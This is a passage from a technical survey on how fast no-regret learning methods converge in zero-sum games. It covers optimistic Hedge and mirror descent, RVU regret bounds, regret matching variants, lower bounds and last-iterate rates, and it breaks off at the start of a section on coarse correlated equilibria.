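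Their simplest case is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that both players use only in round 1. The players then move through rock, paper and scissors in ever longer runs, and each cycle takes nine more rounds than the last. After q cycles, the number of rounds played, t, is roughly proportional to q², but the best action's total payoff has risen only in proportion to q. The gap is twice that total divided by t, so it shrinks like 1/q, or t^(−1/2).

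Discrete steps seem to cause the slowness, since a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at 1/T. This is a 1998 result by Christopher Harris, cited in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). A method can also reach 1/√T in self-play without a worst-case √T regret guarantee. An adversary can force fictitious play's regret to grow in proportion to T, but Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved √T regret for it in generalized rock-paper-scissors when both players start alike, in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025).

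The evidence that RM+ converges slowly in self-play is numerical. Farina and colleagues ran it with alternating updates on a 3 × 3 game, giving later rounds more weight in the average. Convergence slowed after about 10,000 iterations, and over the last million the gap shrank like T^(−0.497), which is close to 1/√T. PRM+, the predictive version, had almost the same slope. The slowest rate they had previously known of for RM+ was T^(−0.74). A finite run on one game can't establish what happens as T grows, but *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) cites this work for the claim that RM and RM+ are "known" to converge no faster than 1/√T in zero-sum games.

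*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) derives the 1/T rate under alternating updates from a condition on each learner's regret, and proves that RM+ violates this condition. The paper doesn't show that the condition is necessary, so RM+ could still converge faster than 1/√T.

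## How does optimism raise the guarantee to 1/T?

The √T in Hedge's bound comes from reacting to payoffs only after they arrive. Optimistic methods choose each strategy using a prediction of the next payoff vector. In self-play, the last payoff vector is a good prediction because uₜ = Ayₜ and the opponent's algorithm changes yₜ only slightly from one round to the next. No learner can predict payoffs that an adversary chooses by flipping coins.

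Suppose both players use Hedge in a game with 10 actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. The best step size for 10,000 rounds is about 0.021. With that step size, the absolute changes in a player's probabilities add up to at most 0.021 per round, so no entry of the opponent's payoff vector changes by more than that. A learner that predicts a repeat of the last payoff vector is therefore off by at most 0.021 per entry, while plain Hedge in effect predicts zero and can be off by 1.

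### Two ways to use a prediction

Optimistic FTRL adds a prediction mₜ₊₁ to the running total:

xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximizes η(Uₜ + mₜ₊₁)·x − ψ(x).

The usual prediction is uₜ, so the last payoff vector counts twice. An action whose total is 3 after losing 1 in the last round is treated as if its total were 2. In the next round, a copy of the newer payoff vector replaces the duplicate, so a bad prediction never enters the running total. With the entropy regularizer, the method is optimistic Hedge, which plays each action in proportion to e^(η(Uₜ(i) + uₜ(i))).

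Optimistic OMD keeps a second strategy, zₜ, which moves only in response to real payoffs:

zₜ = the z that maximizes η uₜ·z − D(z, zₜ₋₁),

xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximizes η mₜ₊₁·x − D(x, zₜ).

The learner plays xₜ₊₁, but the next update starts from zₜ again. When mₜ₊₁ = uₜ, the learner takes two steps with the same payoff vector and keeps only the first.

*Let's be Honest* (2018) shows how to combine the two steps into one when the strategies stay away from the boundary. Going from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ means undoing the old prediction uₜ₋₁, adding the real payoffs uₜ, and adding the new prediction, which is uₜ again:

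∇ψ(xₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(xₜ) + η(2uₜ − uₜ₋₁).

With the entropy regularizer, the strategies never reach the boundary, and this rule produces the same strategies as optimistic Hedge once we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With ψ(x) = ½ Σᵢ xᵢ² and no constraints, it becomes the optimistic gradient step xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η(2uₜ − uₜ₋₁). The one-step and two-step forms can differ if a projection moves a strategy back into the set of probability distributions.

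### A game with two numbers

The effect is easiest to see in a game without constraints. One player chooses any number x and wants to maximize f(x, y) = xy, and the other chooses y and wants to minimize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Plain gradient steps taken simultaneously are

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηyₜ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηxₜ.

The new squared distance from equilibrium is (xₜ + ηyₜ)² + (yₜ − ηxₜ)² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²). The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Each step follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium, so it always ends outside that circle.

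The optimistic steps are

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η(2yₜ − yₜ₋₁), yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η(2xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

Writing the pair as one complex number, wₜ = xₜ + iyₜ, turns these two equations into

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2iη)wₜ + iηwₜ₋₁.

A sequence of the form wₜ = λᵗ satisfies this equation if λ² − (1 − 2iη)λ − iη = 0. The quadratic formula gives

λ = (1 − 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²))/2,

and for η ≤ 1/2 the squared sizes of the two solutions are (1 ± √(1 − 4η²))/2. Every run of the method is a mixture of these two modes. With η = 0.1, the fast mode shrinks to about a tenth of its size in each step and soon disappears. The slow mode has a squared size of 0.9899 per step, so after 100 steps it has shrunk to 0.9899⁵⁰, or about 0.60 of its original size.

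Counting the last payoff twice therefore turns an outward spiral into an inward one, but only if the step size η is small enough. By the same formula, the optimistic steps also spiral outward when η is above 1/√3, or about 0.58.

### A regret bound with a credit for movement

The general proof uses a regret bound from Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*. They called it "regret bounded by variation in utilities", or RVU:

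Regret(T) ≤ α + β Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖² − γ Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖².

For a matrix game, the size of a change in strategy is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, and the size of a change in payoffs is the largest change in any entry. The first sum is the cost of wrong predictions. The second is a credit for the learner's own movement, and it makes the bound useful for self-play. For optimistic FTRL the constants are

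α = R/η, β = η, γ = 1/(4η),

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the regularizer, which is ln n for entropy. For optimistic OMD, γ is 1/(8η).

The proof for optimistic FTRL compares the strategy played, xₜ, with the strategy gₜ that maximizes Uₜ·x − ψ(x)/η. Choosing gₜ in round t would require knowing uₜ in advance. Let Φₜ be the maximum value. Adding the prediction mₜ to the total moves the maximizer from gₜ₋₁ to xₜ, and replacing mₜ with the real payoffs moves it from xₜ to gₜ. The regularizer must be strongly convex, meaning that D(x, y) ≥ ½‖x − y‖², which holds for entropy. The maximizer then beats any other strategy by at least their squared distance divided by 2η. Applying this to both moves gives a lower limit on the learner's payoff in round t:

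xₜ·uₜ ≥ Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ − (uₜ − mₜ)·(gₜ − xₜ) + (‖xₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² + ‖gₜ − xₜ‖²)/(2η).

Summing over the rounds produces the three terms of the RVU bound:

- The differences Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ add up to Φ_T − Φ₀, which is at least the payoff of the best fixed strategy minus R/η.
- The strategies xₜ and gₜ maximize objectives that differ only by the prediction error, so ‖gₜ − xₜ‖ ≤ η‖uₜ − mₜ‖. The error therefore costs at most η‖uₜ − mₜ‖² per round.
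- The path from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ passes through gₜ₋₁, so ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖² is at most twice the sum of the squares of its two legs. The credits therefore add up to at least Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²/(4η).

Setting mₜ = uₜ₋₁ completes the proof. Plain FTRL is the case mₜ = 0, where the regret bound includes η Σₜ ‖uₜ‖². That sum grows in proportion to T even if the payoffs never change, and the subtracted movement term can't offset it.

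The proof works for any prediction that the learner can compute before choosing its next strategy. Syrgkanis and colleagues also analyzed predicting with the average of the last H payoff vectors, which raises β to ηH². This makes the permitted step H times smaller and the final guarantee H times weaker, so in theory using only the last payoff vector is better.

### How the two players' bounds cancel

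With payoffs between −1 and 1, a change in the column player's strategy changes each entry of Ay by at most the size of that change:

‖Ayₜ − Ayₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖.

The row player's prediction cost is therefore at most η times the column player's squared movement. The column player's own regret bound contains a credit of 1/(4η) times the same squared movement. The row player's movement appears in the two bounds in the same way. The sum of both bounds is

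R₁ + R₂ ≤ (ln m + ln n)/η + 2η + (η − 1/(4η)) · P,

where m and n are the numbers of rows and columns and P is the total squared movement of both players. The term 2η covers the first round, when neither player has a payoff vector to use as a prediction. For η ≤ 1/2 the factor in front of P is zero or negative, so the last term can be dropped. At η = 1/2,

R₁ + R₂ ≤ 2(ln m + ln n) + 1.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on T, so dividing by T gives a 1/T bound on the gap of the average strategies. The step size doesn't depend on T either, so the bound holds after every round without restarts.

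The two players can use different step sizes, η and η′, as long as the product ηη′ is at most 1/4. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) uses this freedom when each player knows how many actions the other has. If one player has 10 actions and the other has a million, step sizes of about 0.21 and 1.17 reduce the bound on the sum of their regrets from 33 to 24.

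The regularizer also affects the constant. In their work on optimistic methods for sequential games, Farina and colleagues set the step by the operator norm of A, the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. For a 10 × 10 matrix with entries between −1 and 1, this norm can be as large as 10. Optimistic FTRL with the squared Euclidean regularizer then has a bound of about 19, compared with 10.2 for optimistic Hedge. With 1,000 actions per player, the bounds are about 2,000 for optimistic FTRL and 29 for optimistic Hedge.

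An RVU bound is sufficient for constant regret but not necessary. Optimistic fictitious play has no regularizer, so the argument above doesn't cover it. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves that the algorithm's regret still stays bounded in 2 × 2 zero-sum games whose only equilibrium gives every action positive probability. The proof uses a different technique and holds for any tie-breaking rule.

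### Each player's own regret

A bound on the sum doesn't by itself bound either player's regret, since one could be very large and the other very negative. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, rule this out by using the fact that the sum is never negative. They keep the step a little below the largest permitted value, so that part of the movement credit is left over. With η = 1/4,

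0 ≤ R₁ + R₂ ≤ 4(ln m + ln n) + ½ − ¾P.

The total squared movement P therefore can't exceed a constant, however long the players continue. With 10 actions each, P is at most about 25. Putting that limit into the row player's own RVU bound gives

R₁ ≤ 4 ln 10 + ¼(1 + 25) ≈ 16,

and the same holds for the column player. Syrgkanis and colleagues had studied games in general, where the sum of regrets can be negative, and their bound on individual regret was of order T^(1/4).

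The need for a non-negative sum of regrets is also the main obstacle to extending the argument. *O(T⁻¹) Convergence of Optimistic-Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (Yang and Ma, 2023) studies Markov games, in which the players move through a series of fully visible states. The players must estimate the value of later states, and the sum of their regrets at a state can be negative by as much as the error in those estimates. Yang and Ma show that these errors shrink fast enough to preserve the 1/T rate, but the constant in their bound grows with the fifth power of the number of steps in the game.

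### Eighteen million rounds or ten thousand

Suppose each player has 10 actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the target is a duality gap of 0.001 (equivalently, an exploitability of 0.0005). Hedge's bound on the gap is 2√(2 ln 10 / T), which reaches 0.001 when T = 8 ln 10 / 0.001², or about 18.4 million rounds. Optimistic Hedge with step 1/2 bounds the sum of regrets by 4 ln 10 + 1, or about 10.2. The gap is therefore at most 10.2/T, so about 10,200 rounds are enough.

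| Target gap | Rounds from Hedge's bound | Rounds from optimistic Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 1,020 |
| 0.001 | 18.4 million | 10,200 |

The optimistic bound is smaller than Hedge's from the sixth round on. The difference comes from the step size. To guarantee a gap of 0.001, Hedge needs a step of 0.0005, a thousand times smaller than the optimistic step.

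Tsuchiya shows that the optimistic bound is nearly exact in the worst case. With step size 1/2, the sum of regrets in some games comes arbitrarily close to 2(ln m + ln n) as T grows. When each player has 10 actions, this is 9.2, compared with the upper bound of 10.2. A sharper analysis of this algorithm at this step size could therefore lower the upper bound by at most 1. The main term is the regret from moving away from the even mixture. Plain Hedge incurs the same (ln n)/η even in a trivial game with one better row.

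### Mirror-prox and the excessive gap technique

The first methods with a 1/T guarantee came from optimization, including mirror-prox, which Arkadi Nemirovski published in 2004. It is an extra-gradient method, in which both players take a trial step, compute the payoffs there, and then go back and use those payoffs to take the real step. In the game f(x, y) = xy with step 0.1, this reduces the distance from equilibrium to 0.61 of its starting value over 100 rounds, almost the same as optimistic steps do. But each player needs two payoff evaluations per round, while a method that reuses the last payoff vector needs one.

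Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique followed in 2005. It replaces each best-response payoff in the duality gap with a smoothed version that penalizes the responding player for moving away from a central strategy. The penalty lowers what the row player can gain and raises what the column player must concede, so the smoothed gap can be zero or negative even when the real gap is positive. The method maintains a pair of strategies whose smoothed gap is zero or negative, so their real gap is at most the sum of the two maximum penalties. It reduces these penalties at a rate of 1/T.

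Neither method was designed for two separate learners who see only their own payoffs. Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Anthony Kim built the first algorithm for this setting in 2011, using the excessive gap technique. Its gap shrinks like 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors, and its regret against an arbitrary opponent is of the same order as Hedge's. However, the two players must alternate between different kinds of rounds on a careful schedule. Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether a simpler method, such as a modified Hedge, could do the same.

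In 2012, Chiang and colleagues proposed the two-step form of OMD, using the last payoff vector as the prediction. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, allowed any prediction and applied the method to games. They proved that if both players use exponential weights with a constant step size and count the latest payoffs twice, the gap is of order (ln m + ln n)/T.

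They also showed that mirror-prox is optimistic OMD with a different prediction. Each player predicts the next payoffs by computing them against the opponent's stored strategy zₜ, rather than reusing the last payoff vector. The players never play these stored strategies against each other, so two independent learners could not observe the payoffs, but a solver that controls both sides can calculate them.

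Mirror-prox's extra evaluation gives a better prediction, which allows a larger step. In Rakhlin and Sridharan's regret bound, the negative terms offset the positive ones for steps up to 1, so the two players' regrets sum to at most ln m + ln n. In the 10-action example, that guarantees a gap of 0.001 after about 4,600 rounds, or 9,200 evaluations per player. Optimistic Hedge needs 10,200, so the two guarantees are almost equal for the same amount of computation.

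### What the guarantee assumes

Both players must use methods with suitable RVU bounds, but the methods can differ. The standard forms of regret matching and RM+ lack such a bound, and alternating updates require a different version of the argument.

The payoff vectors must also be exact. If each player estimates payoffs from sampled games, with independent errors of typical size σ, successive estimates differ by roughly σ even when neither player changes strategy. This adds a term of order ησ²T to the regret bound, and the bound's negative terms don't offset it because they depend on how much the strategies change.

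Finally, the step has to suit the scale of the payoffs. If a big blind is worth 100 chips, measuring payoffs in chips instead of big blinds makes them 100 times larger and the largest permitted step 100 times smaller. The guarantee no longer applies if the step is too large, while a step 100 times too small keeps the guarantee but makes the main term of the bound 100 times larger.

*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this last requirement by computing optimistic Hedge's step from the payoffs so far. For games with up to about 80,000 actions per player, the step is 2/√V, where V is the total squared change so far in both players' payoff vectors, starting from zero. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant divides the step by the same constant, so the strategies stay the same. The bound on each player's regret is 80 times the difference between the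 largest and smallest payoffs. In the 10-action example, this guarantees a gap of 0.001 after 320,000 rounds, about 31 times as many as with a well-chosen fixed step but far fewer than Hedge's 18.4 million.

An adaptive step could spoil the 1/T rate if it kept shrinking. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) proves that, for its family of adaptive optimistic methods, the total prediction error is finite in variationally stable games, a class that includes zero-sum games. Each player's step therefore settles at a positive value, and their regret stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues also use prediction errors to set the step of an optimistic gradient method. Their regret bound is inversely proportional to the size of the first payoff vectors, which can be arbitrarily small, so the bound can be arbitrarily large. Tsuchiya and colleagues avoid that factor.

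### Keeping √T regret against an adversary

An optimistic learner with a large fixed step can do badly against an opponent who doesn't cooperate. Suppose two actions have payoffs of (1, −1) in odd rounds and (−1, 1) in even rounds. Either action would break even over time, but the learner predicts that the last payoff vector will repeat, and the next one is always its opposite. After the first round, optimistic Hedge with step 1/2 loses 0.46 in every odd round and 0.76 in every even round, so its regret grows by an average of 0.61 per round. Plain Hedge with the same step also has regret proportional to T, but the average increase is only 0.23 per round.

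Syrgkanis and colleagues remedy this with a wrapper that monitors the prediction errors and reduces the step when they add up. It works for any method with an RVU bound of the right form. The learner tracks the total squared change in its payoffs and compares it with a limit. Whenever the total reaches the limit, the learner doubles the limit and restarts with a step no larger than a constant divided by the square root of the new limit. Against an adversary, the total can grow in proportion to T, so the step falls to order 1/√T and the regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If both players use the wrapper, the sum of their regrets still grows only logarithmically with T.

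Rakhlin and Sridharan reduce the step gradually instead of restarting. They also mix a tiny amount of the uniform strategy into each stored strategy, because their proof would otherwise fail when a probability came too close to zero. This mixing adds a factor of ln T to the bound. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the total squared change in payoffs, so the learner also benefits when the opponent simply changes strategy slowly. If the opponent uses plain Hedge with a step of order 1/√T, the squared changes in its strategy add up to at most a constant, and the optimistic player's regret is only logarithmic in T. However, the opponent's regret can still be of order √T, so the gap of the average strategies may still shrink only at the rate 1/√T.

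*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) gives a guarantee that depends on how far the opponent departs from the prescribed method. The regret bound rises smoothly from nearly constant, when the opponent follows the method exactly, to about √T, when the opponent ignores it. This protection is useful to a program that keeps learning during a match against a real opponent, but unnecessary for a solver that controls both players.

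## Can any method beat 1/T, and do the current strategies converge too?

No self-play method that returns the plain average of all strategies played can guarantee a better rate than 1/T. A solver that may return other strategies can do better, at least when computation is measured in matrix products. The current strategies can also converge, but their rates depend much more on the algorithm and the game.

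### Why averaged play cannot beat 1/T

Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim's *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games* proves the lower bound with a simple family of games. One of the n rows, the good row, gives the row player a payoff of 0, and every other row gives −1, whatever the column player does. The players don't know in advance which row is good. If it is chosen uniformly at random, the row player's first strategy puts an average of 1 − 1/n of its probability on bad rows. The first payoff vector reveals the good row, so the row player can play perfectly from round 2 on. But the first strategy makes up 1/T of the average, so the expected gap of the average strategies is at least (1 − 1/n)/T.

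With 10 rows, the lower bound is 0.9/T, while the upper bound for optimistic Hedge in a 10 × 10 game is 10.2/T. The upper bound grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, but the lower bound never exceeds 1/T. Tsuchiya proved that optimistic Hedge can't avoid the logarithm. It is an open question whether other methods can avoid it when each player sees only their own payoffs. Fictitious play has bounded regret on the game used in Tsuchiya's proof, so that game is not hard for every algorithm.

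The bound of Daskalakis and colleagues applies even to games with two actions and to players with unlimited memory, but it assumes that the players start without knowing the payoff matrix and that the average weights every round equally. In the example, the last iterate can be exact from round 2. Daskalakis and colleagues suspected that final strategies could converge faster than averages.

### Fewer matrix products than 1/ε

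For a solver that controls both players, it is more natural to measure work by the number of queries. In each query, the solver chooses x and y and receives both payoff vectors, Ay and Aᵀx. It can return any pair of strategies it computes from the answers, including a pair it never queried. Mirror-prox and optimistic methods need on the order of 1/ε queries to reach a gap of ε, and for about twenty years no method improved on that.

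The 1/ε rate is the best possible for some broader classes of problems that include matrix games, which gave reason to think it was optimal for matrix games too. But Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, point out that the worst cases behind lower bounds for general convex-concave problems are not matrix games. In a matrix game the payoffs are linear, so every product with A also contains information about the payoffs of other strategies.

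*Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) used this structure to reduce the number of queries to about ε^(−8/9), ignoring logarithmic factors. The same researchers reduced it to about ε^(−2/3) in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026). For a gap of ε = 0.001, ε^(−1), ε^(−8/9) and ε^(−2/3) are 1,000, 464 and 100. After T queries, the newest method has a gap of about T^(−3/2).

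The main idea is easiest to see when strategies are vectors of length at most 1 instead of probability distributions, and the squares of A's entries add up to at most 1. (The payoff also includes a known extra term, since otherwise two zero vectors would solve the game.) The solver builds an approximate copy of A and takes mirror-prox steps, assuming that the error in the copy can't multiply any vector's length by more than τ. If the assumption holds, about τ/ε steps are enough. If a step fails, its products with A reveal a direction in which the error is larger than τ. Correcting the copy in that direction reduces the sum of squared errors by at least τ², so at most 1/τ² steps can fail. The total, τ/ε + 1/τ², is smallest when τ is about ε^(1/3), which makes it about ε^(−2/3).

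When the strategies are probability distributions, the solver needs an extra layer, in which it works through a sequence of easier games. Each game adds a penalty for moving away from the current pair of strategies, and the solver searches for a penalty that keeps the solution close to that pair. The ε^(−8/9) method discards its information about A when it moves to the next game. The newer method keeps that information and also limits how much the games change over the sequence.

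No deterministic method can do much better. Kornowski and Shamir first proved a lower bound of about ε^(−2/5) for zero-sum games and later raised it to ε^(−2/3), which matches the new method up to logarithmic factors. *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (Wu and Fang, 2026) proves that randomized methods also need about ε^(−2/3) queries. An AI research system called Colombo did nearly all the work on that proof.

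These lower bounds apply only to large matrices. Wu and Fang's hard games have roughly ε^(−2/3) actions per player, or on the order of 100 for a gap of 0.001. In a much smaller game, the solver can read the whole matrix. Ten queries with pure strategies reveal every entry of a 10 × 10 matrix, and linear programming then gives an exact solution, whereas optimistic Hedge needs 10,200 rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.001. In a large poker game, regret-based solvers are meant to avoid storing a copy of A. Karmarkar and colleagues say that their result doesn't immediately reduce running time or memory use.

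The new methods don't contradict the lower bound for averaged play, because that bound applies to the average of every strategy played, including the first. A solver can query poor strategies to learn about the matrix A and then leave them out of its answer. If two players played the solver's queries and averaged them, the average would still have an error of order 1/T in the worst case, even if they recovered the whole matrix and played an exact equilibrium from then on.

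### Linear rates and their constants

Some methods converge at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm published such a method for zero-sum games in 2008. In 2021, Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate for the last iterate of optimistic gradient steps, and for that of optimistic Hedge in games with a unique equilibrium. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) extended the Hedge result to sequential games, with a regularizer that sums weighted entropies over the information sets.

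Linear rates are possible because the gap is a piecewise linear function of the strategies. It rises at a positive slope as the strategies move away from equilibrium, whereas a smooth function flattens out near its minimum. The slope depends on the game and can be so small that the linear rate is too slow to be useful.

Suppose the players play two separate games of matching pennies in every round, one for stakes of 1 and one for stakes of 0.001. In the small game, let x be the row player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, and let y be the same difference for the column player. The row player's expected payoff is 0.001xy, which is a scaled-down version of the game xy used earlier to illustrate optimistic steps. If both games share a step size, the large game limits that step size to about 1/2, so the small game behaves like xy with a step size of 0.0005. Each round then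 shrinks the distance from equilibrium by only about one part in eight million, according to the earlier formula.

Suppose the row player starts by always showing heads in the small game, and everything else starts at equilibrium. The gap is then 0.001. The last iterate takes about 18 million rounds to reach a gap of 0.0001. The average gets below that after about 57,000 rounds, because x and y circle the equilibrium about once every 12,600 rounds and most of the error cancels in the average. The average is therefore about 300 times faster here, although its theoretical rate is slower.

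### The last iterates of optimistic methods

The same pair of games shows that the last iterate of optimistic gradient steps can't have a uniform rate better than 1/√T. For any T, if the smaller stakes are 1/√T, the distance from equilibrium after T rounds with step 1/2 is still about 88% of its initial value, so the gap is at least 0.88/√T. Two groups proved in 2022 that the last iterate achieves 1/√T in every matrix game, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The constant grows polynomially with the number of actions.

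A bound on the best iterate is easier to prove. The total squared movement P of an optimistic method stays bounded in self-play, so in at least one of T rounds the strategies move by at most √(P/T). Under projected gradient steps, a player who could gain a lot by switching takes a long step, so a short step implies a small gap. At least one pair of strategies therefore has a gap of order 1/√T.

This argument fails for Hedge, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. If an action has a tiny probability, Hedge barely changes the strategy even when that action would pay much more. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that optimistic Hedge's last iterate can be arbitrarily slow as a result. In their game, the row player pays the column player these amounts, where δ is a small positive number:

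| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player almost always plays top, and the column player mixes almost evenly. From an even start, the column player soon favors right, which makes top better for the row player by almost 1/2 per round. Once the row player has settled on top, left gives the column player only δ more per round than right, so the column player needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to return to an even mixture. By then, top has a lead of order 1/δ in the row player's running total. The column player continues past the equilibrium and ends up almost always playing left. Bottom is now better for the row player by about 1/2 per round, but the row player keeps playing top until the lead is gone.

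The gap can therefore still be a constant after 1/δ rounds, however small δ is. No bound that depends only on the number of actions and T and goes to zero as T grows can hold for this last iterate. The row player's probability of bottom becomes so small that Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to simulate the game. Their theorem also covers optimistic FTRL with the squared Euclidean regularizer, but not optimistic gradient steps, which are a form of OMD. As in the earlier example of swapped payoffs, FTRL is slow to shift away from an action that has built up a long lead, and projected gradient steps are not.

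Other changes to the algorithm can give the last iterate a rate of 1/T. Anchored methods pull each gradient step back toward the starting point with a weight that shrinks over time, but their constants grow polynomially with the number of actions. Adding a small fixed penalty to the game gives nearly 1/T, but the user must choose T in advance, and the guarantee covers only the final pair of strategies. Cai and colleagues point out that a guarantee this limited is easy to get, because the players could run any regret-minimizing algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play its average in round T.

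Their own method extends this trick to every round. Each player runs optimistic Hedge privately and plays the average of the private strategies so far. The observed payoff vector gₜ is then a response to the opponent's average, but the player can recover the vector that the opponent's newest private strategy would have produced:

ĝₜ = t gₜ − (t − 1) gₜ₋₁.

Optimistic Hedge uses ĝₜ for its next update. The pair played in round t is exactly the average iterate of an ordinary run, so its gap is at most 10.2/t when each player has 10 actions. The gaps of all the pairs played add up to order log T. This is useful to players who care about their results in every round, but a solver gains nothing, because it could have computed the same averages from an ordinary run.

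The recovery step is also sensitive to noise. If each observed vector has independent errors of size σ, the errors in ĝₜ are about √2 tσ, so they grow every round. Cai and colleagues prove a last-iterate rate of about T^(−1/5) for players who see only the payoff of the action they took.

### Linear convergence of scale-invariant regret matching

The last iterates of RM+ and PRM+ can cycle forever, even in a 3 × 3 game. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) analyzes IREG-PRM+, a version of PRM+ in which the length of the regret vector never decreases. The inverse of this length acts as the step size. They prove that the length always levels off at a finite value, and that the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every matrix game.

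Their linear rate also requires that the equilibrium be unique and that the final step size times the largest singular value of a matrix B be less than 1. B is the payoff matrix restricted to the actions used in equilibrium, with the value of the game subtracted from every entry. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. Close to the equilibrium, the algorithm resets the regrets of all unused actions to zero, and the rest of the update is almost linear, so the singular values determine the rate.

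Li and Huang tested the theory on 216 random games. In 184 of them, the run settled clearly enough to check the condition on the step size, and all 184 satisfied it. The median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.000. The growth of the regret vector also indicates how close the solver is to equilibrium. In two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, this growth tracked the gap to equilibrium closely enough to replace most of the best-response calculations otherwise used for monitoring, although the proof covers only matrix games.

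IREG-PRM+ evaluates each player's payoffs twice per round. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) covers IRO-PRM+, which needs only one evaluation because it reuses the last payoff vector. With simultaneous updates, the limit on the product of the step size and the largest singular value falls from 1 to 1/√3. In the game xy, optimistic steps spiral outward when the step size exceeds this same value. The convergence result doesn't require a unique equilibrium, but every action the limiting strategies don't use must be strictly worse than those they do.

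Of 240 random games, 163 had a unique mixed equilibrium, and all 163 met the step-size condition. Without tuning, IRO-PRM+ converged at a median of 0.72 times the speed of optimistic gradient steps with a hand-tuned step size. Li and Huang's two rates describe only the final phase, near equilibrium, and each depends on the smallest nonzero and largest singular values of B. If these values are very different, convergence can still take millions of rounds, as in the pair of coin games.

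The table lists the main results for matrix games. T is the number of queries for the solver of Karmarkar and colleagues, and the number of rounds for the other methods.

| Method | Strategies returned | Rate | What the constant depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any self-play method, payoffs unknown at the start | Uniform average | No better than 1/T | At least 1/2, for any number of actions | Proved |
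| Optimistic Hedge | Uniform average | 1/T | Logarithm of the number of actions | Proved |
| Solver of Karmarkar and colleagues (2026) | Any computed pair | About T^(−3/2) | Logarithmic factors in the number of actions and 1/ε | Proved; nearly optimal for large matrices |
| Optimistic gradient | Best and last iterate | 1/√T | Polynomial in the number of actions | Proved; best possible uniform rate for the last iterate |
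| Optimistic gradient | Last iterate | Linear | The game; can be arbitrarily bad | Proved |
| Optimistic Hedge | Last iterate | No uniform rate; linear if the equilibrium is unique | The game; can be arbitrarily bad | Both proved |
| Anchored gradient methods | Last iterate | 1/T | Polynomial in the number of actions | Proved |
| Optimistic Hedge with averages played | Last iterate | 1/T | Logarithm of the number of actions | Proved |
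| IREG-PRM+ | Last iterate | Linear near equilibrium | Singular values of B and the final step size | Proved for a unique equilibrium if the step-size condition holds |
| IRO-PRM+ | Last iterate | Linear near equilibrium | Singular values of B and the final step size | Proved if unused actions are strictly worse and the step-size condition holds |

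## Does the fast rate hold with more players or without zero-sum payoffs?

With more players or without zero-sum payoffs, self-play can still converge at a rate of 1/T, but to a weaker kind of equilibrium than Nash. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players if the payoffs are not zero-sum, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. The first proofs that every player's regret can stay bounded in all finite games date from August and September 2026, and some of their bounds have enormous constants.

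### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a probability distribution over the joint actions of all players such that no player can gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow the distribution.

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first.

| | Go | Wait |
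|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −3, −3 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers take turns going, each earns 1/2 per round on average. A driver who always went instead would earn 1 in half the rounds and −3 in the other half, averaging −1, and one who always waited would earn 0. Neither fixed action beats taking turns, so an even mixture of (go, wait) and (wait, go) is a CCE.

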